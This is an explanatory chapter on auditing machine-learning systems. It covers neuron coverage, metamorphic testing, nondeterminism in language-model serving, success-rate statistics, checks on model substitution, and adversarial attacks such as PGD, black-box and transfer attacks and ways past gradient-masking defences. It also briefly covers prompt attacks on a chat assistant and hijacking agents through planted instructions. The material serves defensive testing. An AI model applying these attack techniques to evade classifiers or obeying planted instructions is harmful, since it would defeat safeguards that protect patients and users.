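AI models have made code review much more powerful in the past year. The best-known case again concerns PHP, whose developers released fixes in October 2026 for two critical flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026), the PHP Foundation had known of the underlying problem since at least 2024, but work on a fix stalled because there seemed to be no practical way to exploit it.

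Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers at the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026, and that one of them identified an exploitable flaw on 11 August. Both flaws involve memory. If PHP ran out of memory while handling a request, it could leave half-finished data behind and later treat that data as complete. After certain fatal errors, it could also keep using memory it had already released.

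A consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says that the model had help from a person, who decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Three weeks after the fix, attackers had made millions of attempts but had only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because a working attack requires details of how each server's copy of PHP was built. Many of the supposed exploits in circulation were AI-generated and did not work. In an interview in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), former White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel similarly says that many reports from AI tools describe flaws that are not real or that no attacker could reach. The programme behind the PHP audit, announced in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), pairs the models with security engineers who review their findings.

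AI has also helped check code by mathematical proof. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that Anthropic used formal verification on more than 100 open-source libraries and found bugs that had survived "trillions of test runs".

These advances concern written code. Using memory that a program has already released is an error whatever the program is for, so a human or AI reviewer can look for this mistake and confirm it by making the program fail. Reviewers have no comparable rule for identifying a wrong weight in a model file.

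### Why the learned part escapes these tools

The code that runs a neural network is short. In a simple network, each layer takes the numbers *a* from the layer before and computes

*z* = *Wa* + *b*, then *h* = max(0, *z*)

where *W* and *b* are weights and the second step replaces every negative number with zero. The code repeats this for each layer, with different weights. It would be identical if the weights came from careful training, from poisoned training or from a random-number generator, so a static analyser can't tell these cases apart.

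Running the code does not help much more. Software testers measure code coverage, the share of lines their tests have run, because an untested line may hide a bug. In a neural network, processing a single photograph runs practically every line. Pei and colleagues found that one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage for most of the networks they tested. A coverage-guided fuzzer, which searches for inputs that reach new lines, therefore has almost no new lines to find after the first input.

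The variety comes from the neurons, each of which computes one of the numbers in *h*. A neuron is "off" when its *z* is negative or zero and "on" when it is positive, so it works like an if-statement. With *n* such neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, called activation patterns, so ten neurons allow up to 1,024. One of the smallest networks in a study described below reads handwritten digits and has 478 neurons, which allow up to 2⁴⁷⁸ patterns, a number with 144 digits. Many of those patterns can never occur, because the neurons depend on the same inputs, but there are still far too many to test. The same growth is also a problem for mathematical proofs about networks.

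Even one test per pattern would not be enough. As long as the pattern stays the same, the logits change in proportion to changes in the pixels, so the model can classify one photograph as "benign" and another with the same pattern as "malignant". A test of one would not reveal an error on the other.

The missing specification is a more basic obstacle, because a tester who could run every pattern would still have to know which answers were wrong. Anyone can check whether a program has sorted a list correctly by looking at the output, but checking the classifier's answer for a new photograph would require a biopsy. The company has biopsy results for its test photographs, but an attacker will send others. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of telling whether an output is correct.

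Pei and colleagues tried to avoid labeling test inputs by hand by comparing several networks that do the same job. If two driving systems turn left and a third turns right on the same road, at least one is probably wrong. Their program, DeepXplore, used gradients to alter inputs until the networks disagreed. It found thousands of errors across 15 networks. In one case, a self-driving system steered correctly on one image but into a guardrail on a slightly darker version.

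An auditor could compare the lesion classifier with other dermatology networks in this way. The comparison would miss any error that all the networks shared, which is a concern if they were all trained on the same public collections and those collections contain few photographs of dark skin. If the networks disagreed, the auditor would still have to find out which one was wrong.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

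DeepXplore also introduced neuron coverage, a replacement for code coverage:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed a threshold *t* on at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons)

The measure treated an inactive neuron like a line of code that no test has run. Inputs that gave 100% code coverage typically activated less than 10% of the neurons, so the measure at least left room for the tests to improve.

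The score depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network where the same test scores 67% with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75. The measure also counts each neuron separately, so a single photograph that activated all *n* neurons would score 100% while covering only one of the 2ⁿ possible activation patterns.

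Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested whether higher neuron coverage finds more faults. They took two standard methods for building adversarial examples and added a term that favours inputs that activate a wider range of neurons. They used these methods to generate 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks that read digits, recognised objects or steered cars, and counted an image as finding a fault if it made the network give a wrong output. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and faults found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against generating tests to maximise coverage, though they do not call the measure useless.

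Earlier work had suggested the same. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion stated in its title. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the early successes. Adversarial examples exist almost everywhere in the space these measures divide up, so a search for them will find plenty whether or not it raises coverage. DeepXplore searched for disagreement and coverage at once, and the search for disagreement may explain most of its success.

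Researchers have proposed many refinements. One divides the range of each neuron's output into sections and counts how many the tests reach, while another measures how much a test input's activations differ from those of the training data. *TensorFuzz* (2018) adapted coverage-guided fuzzing to networks, keeping an input if its activations were far from any seen before. It worked well for finding numerical errors, such as a calculation that returns "not a number". That result is wrong for any network, so the fuzzer could detect it without an oracle.

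*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examined a leading successor called Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For one neuron, NLC is the variance of its outputs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though no test was removed. NLC's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42% from order alone.

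NLC also has no maximum, so an auditor could not write "at least 90% coverage" into the pass criteria. The older measures allow a percentage threshold, but the evidence gives a hospital little reason to think that a classifier tested to 90% neuron coverage is safer than one tested to 60%.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing gives the auditor a partial substitute for a specification. It checks whether the answers to related inputs are consistent, rather than whether any one answer is correct. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two examples for self-driving cars: DeepTest, which shifts, rotates or otherwise transforms road images, and DeepRoad, which uses a neural network to add rain or snow. The auditor may not know the correct steering angle, but it should stay roughly the same when only the weather in the image changes.

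For the lesion classifier, the auditor can use the fact that a mole's diagnosis does not depend on how someone held the camera. With *f* for the label the classifier returns and *R* for a rotation, the relation is

*f*(*R*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

Suppose the auditor rotates the melanoma photograph by 90 degrees and the model's answer changes from "malignant, 82%" to "benign, 60%". One of the answers must be wrong, and the auditor can tell this without a biopsy.

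The auditor could do the same with 1,000 photographs that have no confirmed diagnosis, submitting each in four orientations. If the classifier gives 40 of them different labels in different orientations, at least 40 of its 4,000 answers are wrong. If the service can give different answers for the same unaltered photograph, the auditor has to measure that variation first to avoid mistaking it for an effect of rotation.

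Turning a square photograph by 90 degrees only rearranges its pixels, but turning it by 45 degrees leaves black corners and forces the software to blend neighbouring pixels, so the label might change because of the corners. Some changes that look harmless can alter the correct diagnosis. Dermatologists consider a mole's colour, border and size, so an auditor should not assume that the diagnosis stays the same after a strong colour shift or a crop that removes the edge of the lesion. A dermatologist should approve each relation before the auditor counts violations as errors.

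A classifier can satisfy every metamorphic relation and still be useless. For example, one that labels every photograph "benign" would pass the rotation test. The auditor therefore also needs to test accuracy on photographs with biopsy results, and can use the metamorphic tests to extend the checks to photographs without them.

Rotation is also a mild test, because the auditor tries only a few fixed changes, none of them aimed at the classifier's weaknesses. The threat model for the fraudulent clinic implies a much stricter relation. The label should stay the same under any combination of pixel changes within the permitted limit, because the lesion still looks practically the same. A search that follows the gradient often breaks this relation, while random changes of the same size rarely do.

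## Testing a system that does not always give the same answer

Random variation can distort other tests besides the rotation test. Many AI systems, particularly language models, are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can give different outputs on different runs. An auditor needs to know what causes this variation, because they can switch off some causes but have to measure others.

### Where the variation comes from

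Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a logit for every token that could come next. The server usually picks the token at random, with probabilities

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where *zᵢ* is the logit of token *i* and *T* is a setting called the temperature. With two candidate tokens and logits of 2.0 and 0.5, the server would pick the likelier token 82% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 95% of the time at 0.5. At temperature zero it always takes the token with the highest logit.

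Rounding can make a model's answers vary even at temperature zero. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a network does an enormous number of additions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy hardly varied when the computers used 32-bit numbers, but varied substantially with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits.

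Other users can also affect the order of the additions. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changes in batch size as the main reason that language-model services give varying answers at temperature zero. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) and got the same result every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. A server that received the same set of requests would return the same answers, but users can't control what others send.

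Training also introduces randomness, because it usually starts from random weights and shuffles the examples. An auditor judging a training method therefore has to test several networks trained with it, but an auditor of a single product can ignore this variation.

A product's weights may also change during the audit. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 language-model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Almost all the changes affected models with published weights, where customers might expect the most stability. Two of the companies they contacted replied that they could not share details.

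A system's answers can change by accident. In August 2025, a routing error at the AI company Anthropic sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) puts the share at 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Because of a separate bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because they were too noisy.

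### A thousand runs at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect of batching on Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and this can change the rest of the text because each token depends on the ones before it.

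The lab then rewrote the server's calculations so that they added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. This slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard server, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have since added a deterministic mode based on this work, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The fix doesn't guarantee the same text on a different type of GPU or a different software version.

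### Repeatable and still hard to analyse

Many classifiers hardly have this problem. The lesion classifier picks nothing at random, and it doesn't generate hundreds of tokens over which small differences could build up. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the calculations of ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, on four types of GPU and found that the numbers typically differed by about 0.00001 or less. A shift of that size in the logits would move the melanoma's "82%" by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. It could change a label only if the two logits were almost exactly equal.

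Repeatability makes the auditor's records easier to check, but it does not help much with finding flaws. The classifier would label the altered melanoma photograph "benign, 62%" every time. The network would still have far too many activation patterns to test and no specification to test them against. Repeatability also helps the attacker a little, because an altered photograph that fools the classifier once will keep working until the company changes the system.

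### From pass or fail to a rate

Suppose the lesion company adds a chat assistant that explains results to clinics, and the auditor has written a prompt meant to make it reveal another clinic's results. The assistant might refuse once and comply on the next try, so the auditor sends the prompt 300 times, in separate sessions, and counts the successes. If there are three, the estimated attack success rate is 1% per attempt, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of audits. The report should include the interval, because 1% alone looks more precise than it is.

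No successes in 300 attempts doesn't mean a rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* attempts in a row failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 independent attempts, the bound is about 1%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

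Even 0.1% may be too high if the attacker can keep trying. Someone with a 0.1% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An auditor who made 300 attempts against the same weakness would have had a 74% chance of finding nothing. The pass criterion should therefore depend on how many attempts an attacker can make. If the company wants an attacker with 1,000 attempts to have less than a 5% chance of success, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.005%. Showing that by repetition alone would take almost 60,000 attempts without a success.

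NIST also advises, based on its experiments on hijacking AI agents, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, that testing an attack several times may give more realistic results. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

An auditor who tries each attack only once can't tell from the average how much the success rate would rise with more attempts. If each of ten attacks works half the time, the average starts at about 50%, but nearly all of them will succeed at least once within ten attempts. If five always work and five never do, the average also starts at 50%, but it stays there however often the auditor repeats them. The auditor has to repeat each attack separately to tell these cases apart.

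### Correlated trials and attackers who search

The formulas above assume that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to a wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. An auditor who made all 300 attempts in one afternoon might have reached only the healthy servers, or only the faulty ones.

A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. If the auditor made the 300 attempts in 30 sessions of ten, and the correlation within a session was 0.5, they would count as only about 55 independent attempts. If none succeeded, the upper bound would then be about 5% instead of 1%. Spreading the attempts over different days, accounts and sessions reduces the problem.

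Running the lesion classifier 300 times on one photograph amounts to a single trial. The auditor needs 300 different photographs, preferably of different patients, because tests on two pictures of the same mole are likely to have the same outcome.

The interval also applies only to the kind of input that the auditor sampled. Suppose the auditor makes 3,000 random changes to photographs, all within the permitted limit, and none changes the label. The auditor can conclude that fewer than about 0.1% of such random changes succeed. The fraudulent clinic, however, will search for a change that works and adapt its search to any defence it meets. More random trials would narrow the interval, but the auditor still could not use it to estimate the clinic's chances.

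### The auditor's routine

Before testing, the auditor records and holds constant whatever can be controlled: the hash of the weights, the software versions, the type of GPU, the number format, the batch size, the temperature and any hidden instructions that the company adds to prompts. The auditor should also set the number of attempts in advance, because one who stops after a chance run of failed attempts will report too low a success rate.

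The auditor should measure success rates under the same settings as the live service. If a chat assistant runs at a temperature of 1, testing it at 0 could miss harmful answers that it gives once in a thousand attempts. A deterministic mode is more useful afterwards, when an engineer wants to reproduce a failure and find its cause. The auditor logs every attempt, including unsuccessful ones, with its time, settings and full output.

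The auditor also needs a control set, a fixed group of inputs to rerun throughout the audit to check whether the system has changed. For the lesion classifier, this could be 50 photographs, including some that score close to 50%, where a small change in the weights is most likely to alter the label. If the answers shift by more than rounding can explain, the auditor should ask the company what changed and treat results from before and after the shift as coming from different systems.

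For language models, the control set can be tiny if the service returns log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and compared the average log probabilities at different times. The method could detect a single further step of training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned log probabilities.

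In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model from its text output alone. They look for prompts where two tokens almost tie for first place, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other at temperature zero. At very low temperatures, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and the auditor then sees one of the two answers disappear. At a temperature of 0.001, for example, a gap of 0.01 between the logits makes one token about 22,000 times as likely as the other. With five such prompts per service and three samples of each a day, they detected lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a model to an entirely different one.

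Neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware, so an alarm is only a reason to investigate. A company could also recognise the control prompts and keep answering them with the old model.

### Checking that a service runs the claimed model

A control set can show that a service has changed, but not that it ever ran the model the auditor was promised. A customer who sees only the answers can't compute a hash of the weights. Requiring output identical to a trusted copy's would fail honest companies, because rounding can change the output. Tolerance-based checks avoid this problem by accepting small differences.

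In TAO, the system that Yao and colleagues built, the model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations the model performs. The owner also runs the model on several types of GPU, records how much the results of each operation differ, and sets the limits for these differences at three times the largest ones recorded. For each answer, the service then publishes a hash that ties the answer to the model and the input.

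Anyone with a copy of the model can rerun the calculation within a set period and challenge the answer if it falls outside the limits. The service must then divide the calculation into parts, and the challenger picks the earliest part with an unacceptable result. They repeat this until one operation remains. With two parts per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds for models with roughly 1,000 to 5,000 operations. Checking the last operation takes little computation, either against a theoretical bound on rounding errors or by asking a committee to rerun it and apply the measured limits.

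Yao and colleagues also attacked their own system, using gradients to look for changes that would alter a model's answer but stay within the limits. No attack succeeded against the measured limits, and 1,000 honest runs caused no false alarms. Theoretical bounds that allow for the worst possible rounding let attacks through on up to 58.6% of one group of targets, and those that assume rounding errors partly cancel out still let through up to 2.4%. Rounding can also make a mathematical proof about a network fail on a real computer if the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

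The settings that TAO requires slowed a language model by only 0.3%. TAO's main limitation is that the challenger must be able to run the model, so it suits published models and auditors who have permission to run private ones. An auditor with a copy of the lesion classifier could apply the same principle more simply by sending the live service a few hundred photographs and comparing the percentages with those from a trusted run. Nearly all should match exactly, so a gap of several points would suggest different weights or different code for resizing photographs.

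Random sampling makes language models harder to check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the service and the checker the same random seed, the number that determines which random choices a program makes. Over 98% of the tokens then match, and the checker measures how far the others are from what a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished a model from a version with its weights rounded to 4 bits. It misses more when it has to tolerate larger differences between honest runs. When those runs came from two types of GPU, it had trouble detecting a rise in one model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

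Tolerance can fail when the checker doesn't know the service's settings. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing methods on coding services that ran the claimed model but used different permitted settings, such as switching off its step-by-step reasoning. Every method falsely accused an honest service under at least one setting. When Lu and colleagues compared their own evidence with the default settings only, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%, because the extra data made a harmless difference easier to detect. Widening the tolerance enough to accept every permitted setting meant missing all three altered versions of one model. They got better results by listing the permitted settings in advance and checking whether any one of them could explain all the evidence, which is a good reason to put such a list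 in the audit contract.

A dishonest service may also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies this as the hard case that matters most commercially. If a service did this for a random 5% of requests, an auditor who sent 20 requests would have a 36% chance of receiving no substituted answers. The auditor would need to send about 60 requests to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one, and would still have to recognise it among the other answers.

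## Testing classifiers with adversarial examples

An auditor who knows which model a service runs, and how much its answers vary, can start attacking it. For the lesion classifier, the auditor takes photographs with known diagnoses and searches for changes to them that make the classifier answer wrongly. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried.

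### Which changes count

The auditor must limit what the attacker can change, because a classifier should change its answer when someone replaces a photograph of a harmless mole with one of a melanoma. The auditor therefore defines a perturbation set, which contains every altered version of a photograph that the attacker may submit.

The most common definition limits how far each pixel value can move. If *δᵢ* is the change to value number *i*, the rule is

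|*δᵢ*| ≤ ε for every *i*

The threat model for the fraudulent clinic sets ε to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write this limit as 8/255, or about 0.031. The limit is simple to compute with, keeps any single pixel from changing much, and lets an auditor compare the result with hundreds of published ones.

Another definition limits the total distance, √(*δ*₁² + *δ*₂² + …) ≤ ε, which allows large changes if there are few of them. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a total distance of about 12.2. An attacker could instead use that distance to turn 49 pixels from black to white. This definition fits someone who retouches part of a mole's border.

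Neither limit measures what a dermatologist would notice. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can exceed both limits without affecting the diagnosis. Some auditors therefore use physical rules, which allow any change an attacker could make to the object in front of the camera. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition and stickers that fooled a road-sign classifier. Such changes may be large and visible, but they have to work at different distances and angles and in different light. A physical rule would fit the case of a patient who sticks a dot next to a mole before the clinic photographs it.

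An altered input must still be valid in its domain. Altered malware must still run, and an altered sentence must keep its meaning. Attacks borrowed from image research often break such rules and produce network traffic or programs that could not exist.

The fraudulent clinic controls the image file, so the per-pixel limit is a reasonable place to start. But the clinic has no reason to stay within the limit if nobody at the insurer looks closely at the photographs.

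### How small changes add up

A linear score shows why a change that nobody can see may flip a label. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. The attacker moves every input by 0.03, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each move raises the score by only 0.0003, but together they raise it by

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.3

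Suppose a model labels an input "malignant" when its score is above zero. If the input's score is −0.2, an adversarial change that raises it by about 0.3 flips the label. Random changes of the same overall size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.01, so an auditor who only adds random noise will find almost no label flips.

The nonlinear lesion classifier behaves like a linear score as long as its activation pattern stays the same, and the gradient gives the weights of that score. An attacker who knows the gradient knows whether to raise or lower each of the 150,528 input values.

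### Projected gradient descent

The simplest gradient attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The activation pattern usually changes along the way, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong by the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

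*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)) )

Here α is the step size, "sign" keeps only the direction for each value, and the projection Π returns any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The attack increases the loss, even though its name refers to descent.

Suppose one pixel value in the original photograph is 120, the limit is 8 and the step size is 2. The value must stay between 112 and 128. PGD starts at a random permitted point, say 125. If raising this value would raise the loss, the first step takes it to 127. The second takes it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient then changes sign, the third step takes it to 126. The attack does this to every value at once. After the last step, the auditor checks the label, then repeats the search from other random starting points. The auditor counts the classifier as fooled on that photograph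 if any search succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps, enough for each search to converge.

A poorly chosen loss can make an attack fail. If a two-class classifier's logits are 20 apart, the larger probability rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The usual training loss then has a gradient of zero, and the search for an adversarial example makes no progress. Using the difference between the logits as the loss avoids this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call the loss the key component of an attack tailored to a defence, and say that a higher loss should always mean a stronger attack.

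Other attacks, such as Carlini and Wagner's, look for the smallest change that works. An auditor can use these to report how robust accuracy falls as the limit grows, which is useful when the company and the hospitals can't agree on one value of ε.

### Attacks without the weights

An auditor with black-box access has to replace the gradient with queries. In a score-based attack, the auditor changes the photograph slightly in some direction *v*, then in the opposite direction, and compares the scores:

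slope along *v* ≈ ( *g*(*x* + *hv*) − *g*(*x* − *hv*) ) / 2*h*

where *g* is the difference between the logits, worked out from the percentages, and *h* is a small number. Measuring the slope for each pixel value separately would take 301,056 queries per photograph, which would cost the clinic about €150,000. Practical attacks change many values at once, in random directions or patches. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The clinic's budget of 600 is therefore close to the point where such attacks start to work, and the auditor should record the success rate at exactly that number.

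Some services return only a label. A label-only attack starts with a picture that already gets the label the attacker wants, such as a melanoma labelled "malignant". It blends this picture with a photograph of a harmless mole until the label is about to change, then moves along that boundary and keeps any step that brings the picture closer to the mole photograph.

In a transfer attack, the auditor trains a substitute model, runs PGD on it and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the real service. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Vassilev and colleagues also describe universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to most images and carry over between network designs. With such a pattern, the clinic would need only one query per photograph, so the limit of 600 would hardly matter.

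### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Different researchers tune PGD differently, so their results are hard to compare. The standard remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, including one that uses no gradients. Its inventors call it "parameter-free" (quoted in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026), meaning that the user has no settings to adjust. An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. If one attack fools the classifier on 40 out of 100 images and another fools it on a different 20, robust accuracy is 40%, whereas the stronger attack alone would give 60%.

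Measured robust accuracy can be several points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD alone. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a ResNet-101 with 46.5% robust accuracy after 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% after AutoAttack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their best known robust accuracy, which is the AutoAttack result unless someone has found a stronger attack. Its tests use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The leading CIFAR results in 2026 come from the leaderboard, while the ImageNet result comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 models listed on RobustBench.

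| Test | Largest change per value | Ordinary accuracy of leader | Robust accuracy of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 model with no defence classifies 94.78% of images correctly without an attack and 0% under attack. The leading models do far better under attack, but the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model still falls by 20 percentage points when images are changed in ways that people can barely see.

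The ImageNet figure is probably a little high, because it reflects AutoAttack alone. The leading ImageNet model uses an add-on called MeanSparse. On CIFAR-10, a model with the same add-on scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack that accounted for the add-on reduced its score to 73.10%.

The newest model that Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and progress has slowed since then. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report a robust accuracy of 72.03% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the leader's, and an ordinary accuracy of 95.13%, which is higher than the leader's. They also explain that RobustBench excludes defences that make random choices or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because evaluating these requires more care and computation. If the lesion company uses such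 a defence, the auditor can't rely on AutoAttack.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many published defences turned out to block the search for adversarial examples without removing the examples, which researchers call gradient masking. This showed the need for adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence.

Suppose the lesion company adds a filter that rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient through the filter is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues get around such filters by applying the filter when computing the answer but ignoring it when computing the gradient. The filter's output is close to its input, so the resulting direction is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps.

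Other defences alter the photograph at random before classifying it, for example by shifting it a few pixels. A gradient from one random alteration is unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradients over many alterations. Some defences run so many calculations in a row that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker can then rewrite the problem using other variables that avoid the long calculation.

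Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks fully broke six, leaving them with at most 9% accuracy, and partly broke the seventh. Adversarial training, which doesn't mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all new papers did so. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences and broke all of them. Most added no robustness. The original tests had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks used known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers.

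One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so tiny changes in the input make the logits jump and the gradient becomes useless. A k-Winners model on RobustBench had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Running the gradient-free attack from 30 more starting points and adding another gradient search reduced this to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reduced a different k-Winners network's accuracy to 0.16%.

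The pattern has continued outside image classification. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported attacks that broke 12 defences for language models. An auditor should therefore give little weight to a company's own robustness figure unless the company can show how its testers tried to defeat that particular defence.

### Signs of a weak test

An auditor can often recognise a failing attack from its results. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

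| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step fools more photographs than many small steps | The longer search is probably getting stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Someone with the weights can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the gradient must be misleading |
| Unlimited changes still leave some photographs correctly classified | The attacker could have replaced the mole with a melanoma |
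| Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails | A working gradient should find those examples first |
| Raising the limit doesn't raise the success rate | Every change allowed at 8 is also allowed at 16 |

These checks take little effort, and the auditor should run them even when the company claims no special defence, because networks can mask gradients by accident. A test that passes all five checks may still be weak.

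### An illustrative audit

Suppose the auditor tests the lesion classifier, with its rounding filter, on 400 photographs of benign lesions, each from a different patient. The auditor may change each pixel value by at most 8. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Attack | Photographs still labelled "benign" | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 90% |
| PGD with 100 steps, through the filter | 358 | 89.5% |
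| 1,000 random changes per photograph | 352 | 88% |
| Score-based attack with 600 queries | 272 | 68% |
| PGD on a copy of the classifier, then transfer | 232 | 58% |
| PGD that ignores the filter when computing the gradient | 100 | 25% |
| The same with ten random starts and a better loss | 64 | 16% |
| Worst result for each photograph over all attacks | 60 | 15% |

The classifier passes if an attack makes it label at most 5% of benign photographs "malignant". PGD through the filter succeeds on two out of 400, or 0.5%, so an auditor who stopped there would have passed the classifier. But random changes and the score-based attack both succeed more often than PGD. The auditor removes the limit on how much a photograph can be changed, finds that PGD still fails on most photographs, and concludes that the filter is masking the gradient.

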